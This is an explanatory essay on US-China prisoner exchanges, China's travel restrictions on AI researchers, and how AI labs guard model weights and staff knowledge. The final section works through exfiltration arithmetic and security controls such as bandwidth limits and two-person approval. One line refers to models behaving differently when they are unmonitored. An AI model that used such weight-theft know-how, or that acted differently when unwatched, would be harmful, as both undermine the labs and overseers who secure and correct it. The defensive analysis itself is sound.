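The council also said that no Americans with wrongful-detention status remained in China. This was true only because the US government had not yet given that status to Youlin Chen, the seismologist, who was already in custody.

The exchange probably shortened Xu's imprisonment far more than Ji's. Federal prisoners can earn up to 54 days off for each year of their sentence, so Ji, who had already served more than six years, would probably have been released in the summer of 2025 anyway. Xu had served a little over six and a half years and could have expected to stay in prison until about 2035. At his sentencing, the chief federal prosecutor in southern Ohio had said that Xu would "spend decades in federal prison".

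China probably gained little intelligence from Xu's return. He could describe how the FBI had tricked him, but much of that had come out at his trial, and he can no longer work abroad under a false name. The deal matters more to officers still working, who now have reason to think Beijing will try to get them back if they are caught. That makes a trip like Xu's to Belgium less frightening.

### How Washington decides whom to bargain for

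Under the Levinson Act, passed in December 2020, the US secretary of state reviews the cases of Americans detained abroad and decides whether they are wrongfully detained. The law is named after Robert Levinson, a former FBI agent who disappeared in Iran in 2007.

The act lists 11 factors for the secretary to weigh. Some are about the reason for the arrest, such as credible information that the prisoner is innocent, or signs that the country is holding them mainly because they are American or to extract concessions from the US government. Others are about the legal process, such as whether the country broke its own laws, whether its courts are independent and whether the conditions are inhumane. Another is whether American diplomacy is likely to be needed to get the person out. The act sets no minimum number of factors that a case must meet, and the secretary does not have to conclude that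 the prisoner did nothing wrong.

Consular officers normally visit imprisoned citizens and give their families a list of lawyers, but they do not argue about guilt. Once the secretary of state finds a detention wrongful, the case goes to the special presidential envoy for hostage affairs, who tries to negotiate a release. President Barack Obama created the post in 2015, and the Levinson Act made it permanent.

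Adam Boehler held the post in March 2026. In October, Trump gave it to John Coale, then his envoy to Belarus, according to *Trump appoints John Coale as Special Presidential Envoy for Hostage Affairs* (Attal, 2026). Governments that release prisoners can gain concessions other than prisoners in return. In Belarus, Coale had obtained the release of large groups of political prisoners while the United States eased sanctions on the national airline and on potash, a fertiliser ingredient that the country exports.

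The Levinson Act already allowed sanctions on people responsible for wrongful detentions. In September 2025 Trump signed an executive order that lets the secretary of state name a whole country a "state sponsor of wrongful detention". The White House's *Strengthening Efforts to Protect U.S. Nationals from Wrongful Detention Abroad* allows the secretary to do this on any one of several grounds, including the wrongful detention of an American in the country, the government's failure to release the prisoner after the United States has notified it, or a pattern of unjustly detaining people from third countries.

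According to a memo by the House Republican Policy Committee, the penalties include financial sanctions and visa bans, and the order also covers groups that control territory without being a recognised government. An American official told The National (2025) that a country could easily escape the sanctions "by sending Americans back".

Congress put the designation into law that December. Under the text reproduced by CustomsMobile, the secretary had 60 days to brief Congress on whether countries including Iran, Afghanistan, China, Russia and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro belonged on the list.

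Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, designated Iran the first state sponsor of wrongful detention on 27 February 2026, accusing it of detaining innocent people as "political leverage", according to Iran Watch's *Iran Designated as a State Sponsor of Wrongful Detention* (2026). The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day, so the designation's effect there can't be separated from the attack's. Rubio added Afghanistan on 9 March and demanded that the Taliban release two Americans, Arab News' *US designates Afghanistan as ‘state sponsor of wrongful detention’* (2026) reported. These appear to be the only two designations so far.

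China, unlike those two countries, has a lot of business with the United States to lose. It has met the order's first ground for designation since Rubio declared Chen wrongfully detained, and American officials have suggested they might designate it over his case. Whether they do depends on what Washington is willing to risk.

### What studies of kidnapping found

Michael McCaul, then chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, welcomed the three Americans home in his 2024 *McCaul Statement on Return of Wrongfully Detained Americans from China*, but called their cases part of a "disturbing and growing trend of hostage-taking". Opponents of exchanges think they help cause this trend, because a captor that gets what it wants will take more hostages and others will copy it.

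Brandt, George and Sandler (2016) tested this on terrorist groups in *Why Concessions Should Not Be Made to Terrorist Kidnappers*. They sorted countries into three sets by how often they made concessions, and used a statistical model to find when the rate of kidnappings changed. For 2001 to 2013, they estimated that successful negotiations by terrorists had encouraged 64 to 87 percent more kidnappings, depending on the set of countries. For 1978 to 2013, the estimate was 26 to 57 percent.

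These effects are large, but it is hard to be sure that the concessions caused them. A group that is gaining territory and fighters can kidnap more people and hide them better, which makes its demands harder to refuse. Kidnappings and concessions would then rise together even if neither caused the other.

Mellon, Bergen and Sterman (2017) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?*, a report for the think tank New America. They studied 1,185 Westerners kidnapped by terrorists, militants and pirates since 2001, and found that citizens of countries known to pay did not seem to be taken disproportionately often. However, jihadist groups freed 81 percent of their European hostages but only 25 percent of the Americans, whose government refused to make concessions. Brian Jenkins (2018) of RAND reviewed the evidence in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter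 Kidnappings of Americans?* and found little evidence that the policy protects Americans. Kidnappers often seize whichever foreigner they can reach and learn the nationality later.

Both results can be true, because Brandt and his colleagues looked at how kidnapping changed over time, while the New America researchers compared nationalities. If a French ransom encourages a group to seize more Westerners of every nationality, the total goes up but the French share does not. In that case, if one country alone refuses to pay, its citizens face the extra kidnappings but get few of the releases. Refusal only works if most of the other targeted countries refuse too.

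### A state can choose its prisoner

Jenkins's explanation does not apply to states. Border officers see a traveler's passport before any arrest, so a state can choose an American, or an American with a particular employer, and wait for that person to arrive. If concessions do encourage captors, the effect should therefore be stronger for states than for a gang that kidnaps travelers on a desert road.

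The effect is also weaker for states than for terrorist groups. A ransom funds the weapons and vehicles used in the next kidnapping, but a returned spy brings in no money. Terrorist groups can use almost any amount of money, while a state that trades prisoners for prisoners runs out of people it wants back. A state's tourism, investment and universities also suffer if foreigners stop coming.

Reliable figures on state detentions are scarce. The State Department does not publish how many Americans it considers wrongfully detained. The Foley Foundation counted at least 54 Americans held hostage or wrongfully detained in 17 countries in 2024. In September 2025, officials said the Trump administration had freed 72 "detained" Americans since January. That exceeds the foundation's count for all of 2024, presumably because the officials included people who were never designated as wrongfully detained.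 The figures cover different people, so they cannot be used to estimate the effect of swaps.

Russia's record is the most suggestive evidence that prisoner exchanges encourage further arrests. In December 2022 it exchanged the basketball player Brittney Griner for Viktor Bout, an arms dealer in an American prison. Less than four months later it arrested Evan Gershkovich, an American journalist. It released him in August 2024 in a larger exchange that brought home Vadim Krasikov, who had murdered a man in Berlin for the Russian state. The Griner deal may well have encouraged the Gershkovich arrest, but Russia had wanted Krasikov back since before that deal, so it already had a motive to seize someone valuable enough to trade for him.

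There is less evidence from China. Its officers arrested Chen before the 2024 exchange, so the exchange itself cannot have prompted the arrest, though negotiations had reportedly been going on for months. They detained Min Zin, the Myanmar scholar, a year and a half after the exchange. Two arrests are too few to establish a trend, and China may have wanted both men for reasons other than trading them. People who think China learned to trade prisoners usually point to an earlier case, the arrest of the Huawei executive Meng Wanzhou in Canada.

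### What the families say

Families of prisoners tend to reject the terms of this debate because it weighs a real person in a cell against future victims who are only a guess. Refusing a deal also puts the whole burden of a national policy on people who did not choose it. The Foley Foundation exists because the United States refused to pay a ransom for the American journalist James Foley, whom the Islamic State killed in 2014 after freeing several of his European cellmates for ransom.

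The families' case is stronger when waiting is more dangerous. In August 2026 Patricia Hubbard Fox, whose 73-year-old brother Stephen Hubbard was in a Russian prison, wrote an open letter to Trump about "constant beatings, torture and starvation". If he had died there, the United States would have kept whatever it might have traded for him and perhaps deterred another arrest, though nobody could ever identify which one.

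It is harder for the families to answer the argument that a deal for one prisoner can leave others worse off. Russia released Hubbard that October. Eric Lebson of Global Reach, which represents five other Americans held in Russia, said their families would have "a hard time understanding" why the deal had left the five out (Litvinova and Tucker, 2026, *Russia frees American Stephen Hubbard after over 4 years in prison*). Hubbard was the only American in Russia designated as wrongfully detained, although advocates say others deserve the designation. His release brought the official count of wrongfully detained Americans there to zero while others remained in prison, as had happened in China two years earlier.

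### Russia's "exchange pool"

On 9 October 2026 Dmitry Medvedev, a former president who is now deputy head of Russia's Security Council, wrote that Russia would probably have to "fill up the exchange pool with European and American idiots". Кондратьева (2026), in *Медведев*, a report for the state news site Vesti, writes that he was reacting to the detention by police in Montenegro of Mikhail Zvinchuk, the founder of Rybar, a popular pro-war Telegram channel. Medvedev quoted a proverb about howling with the wolves you live among, and said there was no other way to get Russians out.

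Within days Russia's security service, the FSB, arrested a Swedish citizen near the Estonian border on terrorism charges and the Japanese journalist Yuki Imai on the Pacific island of Sakhalin on espionage charges, according to Euronews' *Russia detains Swedish citizen as Moscow eyes future prisoner swaps* (2026). The FSB was not necessarily following Medvedev's suggestion. He is known for wild threats, the arrests may have taken weeks to prepare, neither Sweden nor Japan was holding Zvinchuk, and Imai is not from one of the regions Medvedev named.

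The post is better evidence about motive. A senior official said that Russia takes foreigners in order to trade them, which governments normally deny. He was also reacting to an arrest rather than a generous deal. If officials in Moscow think this way, Western countries make foreign prisoners more valuable to Russia each time they catch a Russian whom Moscow wants back, regardless of what deals they have made before. They can't realistically stop arresting spies to avoid this.

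Hubbard came home less than two weeks later. The retired teacher from Michigan had been in Russian custody since 2022, and a closed court had sentenced him to nearly seven years for fighting as a mercenary in Ukraine. Trump said he had asked Vladimir Putin by phone the week before to release Hubbard, and that the United States had given up nobody in return. He called it "no 'swap'", as quoted in CBS News' *U.S. citizen Stephen Hubbard released by Russia after 4 years in jail*. The Kremlin's spokesman said Putin had acted for "humanitarian considerations".

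Trump's statement may be accurate about prisoners. But in the week of the phone call he also waived sanctions on Russia that Congress had passed by a large majority, and shortly before that he had announced a deal to import Russian diesel. PBS News' *Russia frees American Stephen Hubbard after over 4 years in prison* (2026) describes these moves as the background to the release. No one has shown that Russia freed Hubbard in return for them, and Trump had other reasons to make them, including high fuel prices before the midterm elections. Putin may just have wanted to maintain a useful relationship, and releasing an elderly prisoner who might die in custody was an easy way to do it. In either case, Hubbard would still have been useful to Russia under a ban on prisoner exchanges.

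### When does a detention pay?

A simple model makes it easier to see what refusing to trade can achieve. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose a state gains from detaining a researcher if

$$K + pT > C$$

where $K$ is the value of the knowledge it gets by questioning the prisoner, $p$ is the chance that another government will make a trade, $T$ is what the trade would be worth, and $C$ is the cost of the detention, including lost visitors and sanctions. The formula leaves out the chance of recruiting the prisoner, which would add to the left-hand side.

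Suppose a trade for either a historian, like Xiyue Wang, or an engineer from a leading AI lab is worth 10 and has a 50% chance of happening, and the cost is 4. The historian knows little that the state wants, so $K$ is 1, while $K$ for the engineer is 6.

| Prisoner | Home government | $K$ | $pT$ | $K + pT$ | $C$ | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historian | May trade | 1 | 5 | 6 | 4 | Yes |
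| Historian | Never trades | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | No |
| AI engineer | May trade | 6 | 5 | 11 | 4 | Yes |
| AI engineer | Never trades | 6 | 0 | 6 | 4 | Yes |

Refusing all trades protects the historian but not the engineer. The interrogators still get what the engineer knows, and the refusal means nobody will bargain for the engineer's release.

For the historian, the refusal doesn't have to be perfect. The detention stops paying once $p$ falls below

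$$\frac{C - K}{T} = \frac{4 - 1}{10} = 0.3$$

so a government that trades now and then may still deter the arrest, provided the captor thinks the odds are poor. For the engineer the same sum is negative, and no value of $p$ is low enough. Raising the cost from 4 to 7 changes that, but only if the captor puts the chance of a trade below 10 percent. Few governments could make such a promise believable after their own record of exchanges, and they would have to keep it while a prisoner's family appeared on television.

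Sanctions that end when the prisoner comes home also have a weakness. Suppose the captor loses 5 for each year it holds the engineer. If its interrogators can learn what they want in three months, it loses 1.25 on top of the original 4, a total of 5.25, but gains knowledge worth 6. It can then send the engineer home and even present the release as a humanitarian gesture. Such sanctions work better against a captor that is holding out for a trade, because its losses grow while it waits.

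A penalty that continued after the release would affect even a captor that only wanted to question the prisoner. Four years of it would make arresting the engineer not worthwhile, almost regardless of how likely a trade was. But the captor would then gain nothing by releasing the prisoner early, and the families would be right to object. A government could compromise by dropping most of the sanctions on release and keeping a few for a fixed time, such as visa bans on the officials involved.

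Nobody outside the detaining state knows what it expects to learn from a detainee, and the people who decide on an arrest may not suffer the consequences. A provincial security officer can earn a promotion for catching a spy while the tourism ministry loses visitors. Threats aimed at a country's leaders do little to prevent an arrest that they hear about only afterwards, although the threats may still persuade them to release the detainee.

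## Meng Wanzhou's arrest and China's travel limits on AI researchers

In December 2018 Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of Huawei, at the request of the United States, and China detained two Canadians nine days later. All three left for home within hours of each other in September 2021. Chinese officials also began to worry about further arrests. In 2025 they advised leading AI researchers to avoid the United States, partly in case the US government used one of them as a bargaining chip. China's restrictions have since expanded well beyond what is needed to address that risk, and some AI executives now need permission before their children can take a short trip abroad.

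### The case against Meng

Canadian officers arrested Meng, a daughter of Huawei's founder, on an American warrant on 1 December 2018 while she was changing planes in Vancouver. The case concerned a presentation she gave to an HSBC banker in Hong Kong in 2013, after news reports linked Huawei to Skycom, a company that had tried to sell American computer equipment to Iran. Meng described Skycom as a business partner. Prosecutors said Huawei controlled it, and that her false account led HSBC to clear Skycom's payments through the United States and risk penalties under American sanctions.

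The American charges against Meng were bank fraud, wire fraud and conspiracy, though Fortune (2019) reported the claim as a violation of sanctions on Iran. The difference mattered because Canada extradites people only for conduct that would also be a crime there, and it had lifted most of its sanctions on Iran in 2016. Meng's lawyers argued that HSBC had therefore risked nothing under Canadian law. Judge Heather Holmes rejected this argument in May 2020, finding that the essence of the case was fraud. At the final hearings in August 2021, she remarked that it was unusual to see a fraud case with no actual harm so many years later, but she never had to decide on the extradition.

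China called the arrest political persecution, meant to hold back its technology companies. Donald Trump made that claim easier to believe ten days after the arrest, when he told Reuters that he would intervene in the case if it helped him get a trade deal with China. Prosecutors may still have had a sound case.

### Kovrig and Spavor

On 10 December China detained Michael Kovrig, a Canadian diplomat on leave who was working for the International Crisis Group, and Michael Spavor, a businessman who organised trips to North Korea. Kovrig later told the Canadian broadcaster CBC that he spent nearly six months in solitary confinement and that interrogators questioned him for six to nine hours a day. Meng spent most of her case on bail in a house she owned in Vancouver, wearing an ankle monitor.

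Canada said China had detained the two men in retaliation. China said they were suspected of endangering national security and that their cases had nothing to do with Meng's, but its officials repeatedly undermined that denial. In January 2019 its ambassador to Canada, Lu Shaye, responded to the accusation of retaliation by writing of China's "self-defence". In June 2020 a foreign ministry spokesman said that ending Meng's case could "open up space" for resolving the two Canadians' situation. Chinese prosecutors charged both men with spying that month, about three weeks after Holmes ruled against Meng.

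On 24 September 2021 Meng accepted a deal in which American prosecutors would drop the charges if she kept to its terms until December 2022. She pleaded not guilty but agreed to a statement that what she had told HSBC was untrue. She flew home that day, and so did Kovrig and Spavor. Chinese officials said they had released the men on bail for medical reasons, and the White House denied any link between the cases. If medical bail were the whole explanation, two men held in different cities would both have become ill enough for release just as Meng was leaving Vancouver.

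Spavor later accused Kovrig of passing information from their conversations to the Canadian government without Spavor's knowledge, and reached a settlement with Ottawa. Kovrig said he had been open about his work as a diplomat. The dispute makes it more plausible that Chinese officers had real suspicions about the two men, but it doesn't explain the timing of the arrests or the releases.

China's detention of Michael Kovrig and Michael Spavor may not have won Meng a better deal. American prosecutors had reportedly discussed a similar agreement with her lawyers in late 2020, but she would not admit wrongdoing. The extradition judge's doubts about the case also gave prosecutors a reason to settle before the ruling.

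### Advice to stay away from America

When the *Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 on the advice to AI researchers, it mentioned Meng's case as a precedent. GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel* notes that the warnings came from officials in the technology hubs of Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang province, and that there was no official ban. The officials wanted executives to visit the United States and its allies only when absolutely necessary, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns*. Including the allies makes sense if Meng was the example, since Canada arrested her.

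Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, skipped the AI summit in Paris that February because of these concerns, and the founder of another AI company cancelled a trip to the United States, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *China's government tells AI researchers to avoid traveling to U.S* (2025). Liang had some reason to be cautious about Paris, since French police arrested the basketball player Daniil Kasatkin four months later at the request of the United States.

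An American prosecutor would still have needed a charge against the head of a Chinese AI company, and in early 2025 there was no obvious one. That may have changed in September 2026, when three US agencies accused Chinese companies of covertly distilling American models. A prosecutor could try to build a criminal case on that accusation against the people responsible.

The officials also worried that travellers would give away confidential information about China's progress (The Korea Times, 2025). Anyone who did go abroad had to report in detail on their contacts after returning, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Authorities Instruct AI Entrepreneurs to Avoid Visiting the US*. Such debriefings can protect secrets and also collect other people's.

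DeepSeek staff soon faced a stricter rule. NDTV, citing the technology news site The Information, reported that DeepSeek's owner, the hedge fund High-Flyer, was holding the passports of key employees, especially in research and development, so that they could not leave China without approval. Outsiders could not tell whether the company or the government had ordered this. DeepSeek had only about 130 employees at the time, so the rule can't have covered many people.

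### The founders of Manus

Manus, which makes an AI agent, started in China and later moved its headquarters to Singapore. In December 2025 the American company Meta announced that it was buying Manus for about $2 billion and that Manus would close its operations in China. Fortune (2026) reported that Chinese authorities said they would review the deal because Manus still relied on Chinese talent and technology.

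In March 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, summoned Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, and chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to a meeting in Beijing. Both men lived in Singapore. Officials questioned them about possible violations of foreign investment rules and then told them they could not leave China, according to Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). OODA Loop noted that they could still travel within the country.

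In April the Chinese government ordered Meta to undo its purchase of Manus. By June Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems, and the founders were trying to raise $1 billion to buy the company back (Stan, 2026, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*). Manus announced in August that it would operate independently again, according to CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026). It is unclear whether Xiao and Ji have been free to leave China since.

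### From passports to a regulation

In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Chinese government had begun requiring leading AI specialists at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get official approval before any trip abroad (Bloomberg Law, *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms*, 2026). China had long held the passports of academics, public employees and executives of state-owned companies. Nusca (2026), in *China restricts travel for top AI talent*, noted that the focus on AI and the extension to private companies were new.

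Some employers collected their researchers' passports, saying the work might expose them to state or commercial secrets. They presented this sometimes as company policy and sometimes as government guidance. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* calls the practice an informal exit ban without judicial review. That seems fair, since a researcher whose employer holds their passport can't leave the country even if the law allows it.

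On 31 July the government published a formal rule, which took effect on 15 September. Sinocism translated it into English as *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026). Under Article 4, the commerce ministry and other national authorities can stop a Chinese citizen from leaving if the person has broken rules on exporting or importing technology and may have endangered the country's industrial or technological security by doing so. The article limits exit bans for other offences, such as harming national security while abroad, to three years, but sets no limit for this one.

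Two Chinese lawyers, Song and Guan (2026), stress that a travel ban requires a violation, and that nobody may lose the right to travel solely because of their occupation or employer. The authorities must also explain the ban in writing and say how to challenge it. The text of the rules is therefore narrower than the description in BNN Bloomberg's *China imposes new travel restrictions on citizens and foreigners* (2026), which says they bar citizens whom the state considers a potential threat to technology security.

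These safeguards are weak in practice. The ministry that imposes the ban also decides whether there was a violation, and under Article 6 it can withhold its reasons if they might affect national security. Researchers also can't easily tell what counts as a violation. Song and Guan advise companies to consider whether remote access or even a conversation could amount to exporting controlled technology. An engineer answering a question after a conference talk might not know whether going beyond the published paper would count as an export.

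China's internet regulator said the rules targeted illegal activity, not ordinary people with legitimate reasons to travel, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). Taiwan still warned its people to take extra care on visits to China, because Beijing regards them as Chinese citizens. As of 6 November, TIMEWELL (2026), a Japanese company that tracks export controls, had found no reported use of the technology provision.

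The informal controls have kept growing. On 28 September Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now needed official approval to go abroad, even briefly. The Taiwanese news site Newtalk noted that this was not a blanket ban and might not apply to every restricted executive's family. Officials planned to add more people to the list over time, according to the Ukrainian site InternetUA. Article 4 does not mention relatives, so officials must be relying on some other power or on executives' reluctance to refuse.

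### Protection, secrecy, emigration or control of companies?

The fear of another Meng case explains the 2025 advice well, because that advice was about the United States and its allies, but it explains the later controls poorly, because they cover travel to any country. The September regulation also includes a separate system for protecting travellers. Under Article 2, officials publish warnings about dangerous destinations and, in the worst cases, try to persuade people not to go. If the government mainly wanted to keep AI researchers out of American jails, it could have used that system without restricting their passports.

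There is good evidence that officials want to prevent leaks. They asked returning travellers about their contacts, and High-Flyer applied its travel limits mainly to research staff. DeepSeek publishes its model weights and describes much of its work in papers, so its remaining secrets are mostly unpublished plans and tacit knowledge. An employee who wants to leak these can do so online from home, so travel limits are more useful for preventing careless talk abroad or private meetings between engineers and foreign intelligence services.

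The family restrictions are the clearest sign that the government also wants to stop people from emigrating. Executives whose families are still in China have a strong reason to come back, whereas restricting a ten-year-old's travel doesn't protect any secrets. NDTV also cited fear of losing key employees as a motive for the DeepSeek controls, and *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) reported that officials feared Western companies would poach top engineers.

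Officials may be worrying about a shrinking problem. The Next Web wrote that the migration of AI talent to the United States had fallen by 89 percent since 2017. Losing a few exceptional people can still badly hurt a country, as it hurt the United States to drive out Qian Xuesen.

In the Manus case the government wanted to stop a sale. Officials asked the founders about investment rules, and a month later ordered Meta to undo the deal. China routinely bars people from leaving while it investigates them, so the exit bans may have begun as standard procedure. They were still useful to the government, because Xiao and Ji could have resisted more freely from Singapore, and Meta could have closed the Chinese offices and kept the two people it most wanted.

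How the restrictions might be lifted depends on the motive behind them. The United States could reduce the fear of arrest by promising a particular visitor safe passage, but no American promise would help if Beijing is worried that the visitor will talk too freely or accept a job.

### Foreigners in China and Chinese researchers in America

In January 2019 the US State Department warned that China was using exit bans to coerce Americans, including by keeping a family in the country to lure a relative back. The family appears to be that of Victor and Cynthia Liu, American siblings whom China had barred from leaving in 2018 while it looked for their father, a former bank official. China let them leave two days after Meng went home, which suggests that her case had delayed their release too.

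Canada warned its citizens that month about arbitrary enforcement of Chinese law, after a Chinese court raised a Canadian's 15-year drug sentence to death. China promptly issued its own warning about Canada, citing Meng's arrest (Reints, 2019, *China Issues a Travel Advisory for Canada As Relations Continue to Decline*). Exit bans are one reason the US government still advises Americans to be careful in China.

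Companies have had reason to take such warnings seriously. In July 2025 the Chinese government confirmed that it had barred Chenyue Mao, an American banker at Wells Fargo, from leaving the country because of a criminal case, and the bank suspended travel to China. The same month, the *Washington Post* reported that China had also stopped an American employee of the US Commerce Department from leaving. He had gone to visit family and had not mentioned his government job on his visa application.

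An AI engineer could easily make a similar mistake. TIMEWELL is right that Article 4 applies only to Chinese citizens, but Article 3 of the new regulation covers travellers of any nationality. It lets officials demand electronic data and refuse to let someone enter or leave over a false statement. An American who writes "tourism" on a form and then gives a talk at a university has given officials grounds for such a refusal. Visitors can also be detained, as two scholars, Chen and Min Zin, now are in China.

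Chinese researchers also have reasons to fear travelling to the United States. In January 2024 China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, complained that American border officers were turning away dozens of Chinese people every month, including students with valid visas, and had questioned some for up to eight hours. A 2020 presidential order bars entry to many Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's military. In May 2025 Marco Rubio said the government would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students in critical fields or with links to the Communist Party.

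The United States mostly restricts travel by refusing people entry, while China has more often stopped them from leaving. Being turned away at an airport can end a student's doctorate, but the student is still free to go home. Both practices similarly discourage scientific exchange, because a Chinese researcher in California who might not be let back into the United States will skip a conference in Shanghai, and so will an American who might not be allowed to leave China.

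### Conferences and contacts on AI safety

No one has measured how much research these risks have prevented. Papers and model weights still cross borders freely. Li, a political scientist at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, said in *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) that "what stops moving is the tacit layer". That could be a serious loss if AI resembles the lasers Harry Collins studied, which scientists could not build from written instructions alone. Li expected elite researchers to keep moving while students and mid-career engineers became stuck. China's travel approvals have so far worked the other way round, applying to the most important people first.

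The travel limits give ambitious young researchers a reason to leave before anyone considers them important, a risk Bloomberg raised in its September report. They also give those already abroad a reason not to come home. China needs both groups because it attracts few outsiders, despite a new visa for scientists and generous grants. For every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one had gone the other way, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). Damien Ma, director of the research centre Carnegie China, told a Singapore newspaper that "carrots are more important than sticks" in keeping talent, Nusca reported.

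Conference organisers can avoid some of these problems by meeting outside the United States. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, added a second site in Mexico City in 2025, partly because so many researchers had trouble getting American visas. Meeting in a neutral country that would refuse extradition also reduces the risk of arrest at American request. But a Chinese engineer now needs permission to travel to Singapore or Mexico City as well as to San Francisco.

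Contacts on AI safety have survived so far. Leading Chinese and Western scientists have met in England, Beijing, Venice and Shanghai since 2023 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where they agree on joint statements about the most serious risks. Most participants are senior academics or former officials. They don't need to know exactly how any company tests its models to agree that a model should never help someone build a biological weapon.

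China's travel limits apply to the company engineers who know this work firsthand. They and their American counterparts could tell each other a great deal about which safety tests fail and how models behave when nothing indicates they are being monitored, and much of it would help both countries with little harm to either. But these engineers also know how their companies train models, and the officials who approve a trip can't monitor every conversation. The officials may refuse the trip, or approve it and ask for a full account afterwards, which would make the Americans more guarded.

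Video calls would avoid the need to travel, but few people will discuss an embarrassing safety failure on a call that either government might be recording. If the meetings were in China, the Chinese engineers would not have to ask permission to travel, but engineers from American labs would take the same risk that Kovrig and Chen took, while having far more valuable knowledge than those two had.

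## How AI labs protect their models and staff

When an engineer from an AI lab visits family abroad, the lab can wipe its secrets from the engineer's laptop before the trip, but it can do much less about the ones the engineer remembers. The scale most people use to rate security at AI labs covers only model weights, which are easier to protect than memories. Even on that scale, outside assessments in late 2026 put OpenAI and Anthropic at a level that should stop criminals but not a determined state.

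### Five sizes of attacker

RAND (2024) published the scale after interviewing 32 experts, including security staff at leading AI companies and government specialists. It sorted attacks into five classes by the attacker's staff, time and money. A lab reaches a security level (SL) when it can probably stop attacks of the matching class. RAND also listed ways to steal weights and estimated which attackers could manage each one. Irregular, a security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, puts the number of these methods at 38 in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*.

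| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state services | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
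| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

An employee acting alone, as Linwei Ding seems to have done at Google, belongs to the third class. If an intelligence service recruits such an employee, the lab faces a threat of the fourth or fifth class, because state operations can combine hackers with recruiters and burglars.

RAND concentrated on weights partly because a thief who has them can run the model for a fraction of a cent per word, without paying for the data, chips and research behind it. Weights are also comparatively easy to guard, since the files are huge and few employees need to read them in full. A model's architecture, the plan of how its parts connect, is small enough to leave "in the mind of an engineer".

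### What the upper levels require

The first step is to keep few copies of a model's weights, on a small number of closely monitored machines. Researchers can then use the model through an interface that returns answers but never the weights. But the speaker in *Security*, an undated talk hosted by the research group FAR.AI, said that researchers sometimes still had weights on their laptops.

The next step is to limit how fast data can leave those machines. A model with a trillion weights takes up about a terabyte, or $8 \times 10^{12}$ bits. Over a connection of 100 megabits per second, a thief would need

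$$\frac{8 \times 10^{12}}{10^{8}} = 80{,}000 \text{ seconds}$$

which is about 22 hours. With a limit of one megabit per second, the same theft would take 93 days, and the security team would have a good chance of noticing it. Customers would still get their answers, because a machine that writes 10,000 words a second sends out only about half a megabit. At SL5 the limit has to be physical, since an intruder who controls the machine could switch off a limit set in software. None of this protects research know-how. A 50-kilobyte note on how to train the model would get through the slower connection in less than half a second.

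Labs can also protect weights with hardware. Some chips decrypt data only inside a sealed area where the calculations take place, so even the machine's administrator cannot read it. For SL5, RAND wanted purpose-built devices that release only a model's answers, similar to the sealed devices banks use to guard encryption keys. It also wanted labs to train models on networks with no outside connection.

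Two-person approval prevents anyone from copying the weights alone. If one employee in a hundred would help a thief, and two employees decide independently, the chance that both would help is one in 10,000. But the second approval adds no protection if a colleague approves a friend's request without reading it. Insider programmes, which combine background checks with monitoring for unusual behaviour, are supposed to catch employees looking for such a colleague.

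RAND concluded in a 2024 report that SL5 was not yet possible and that labs would probably need help from the national security agencies to reach it. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, the report's lead author, Nevo, has since proposed a national effort to reach SL5. Security specialists have also drafted a first SL5 standard, starting with buildings and hardware that a lab would have to plan years ahead.

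RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* describes 44 ways to steal research ideas and proposes a separate scale for know-how, with five levels of protection against the same five classes of attacker. According to the paper, a thief can get some ideas from a brief conversation or a glance at a screen, and know-how is "far harder to contain" than weights. A lab could therefore be at SL4 for its weights and still have an employee reveal the method behind them in a dinner conversation.

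### Where the labs stand

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, told the newspaper they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" (Mehta, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. Reuters could not verify the report (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*).

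Anthropic's objection is reasonable, but its own account of its security is not much more flattering. In August the company said that its protections were meant to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. It put sophisticated insiders out of scope, along with states that attack through chains of software flaws nobody else has discovered. It added that no other leading developer could stop these threats either. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's detailed reading of the company's document, lists ten controls that protect the model weights, including two-party approval and limits on outgoing data. Anthropic blacked out its caveats on six of the ten, so outsiders cannot tell which of them have known weaknesses.

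The other labs' public frameworks reveal more about their security goals than about what they have achieved. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's framework recommended SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research and SL4 for models that could automate it. OpenAI's April 2025 framework listed security practices but did not place the company on RAND's scale.

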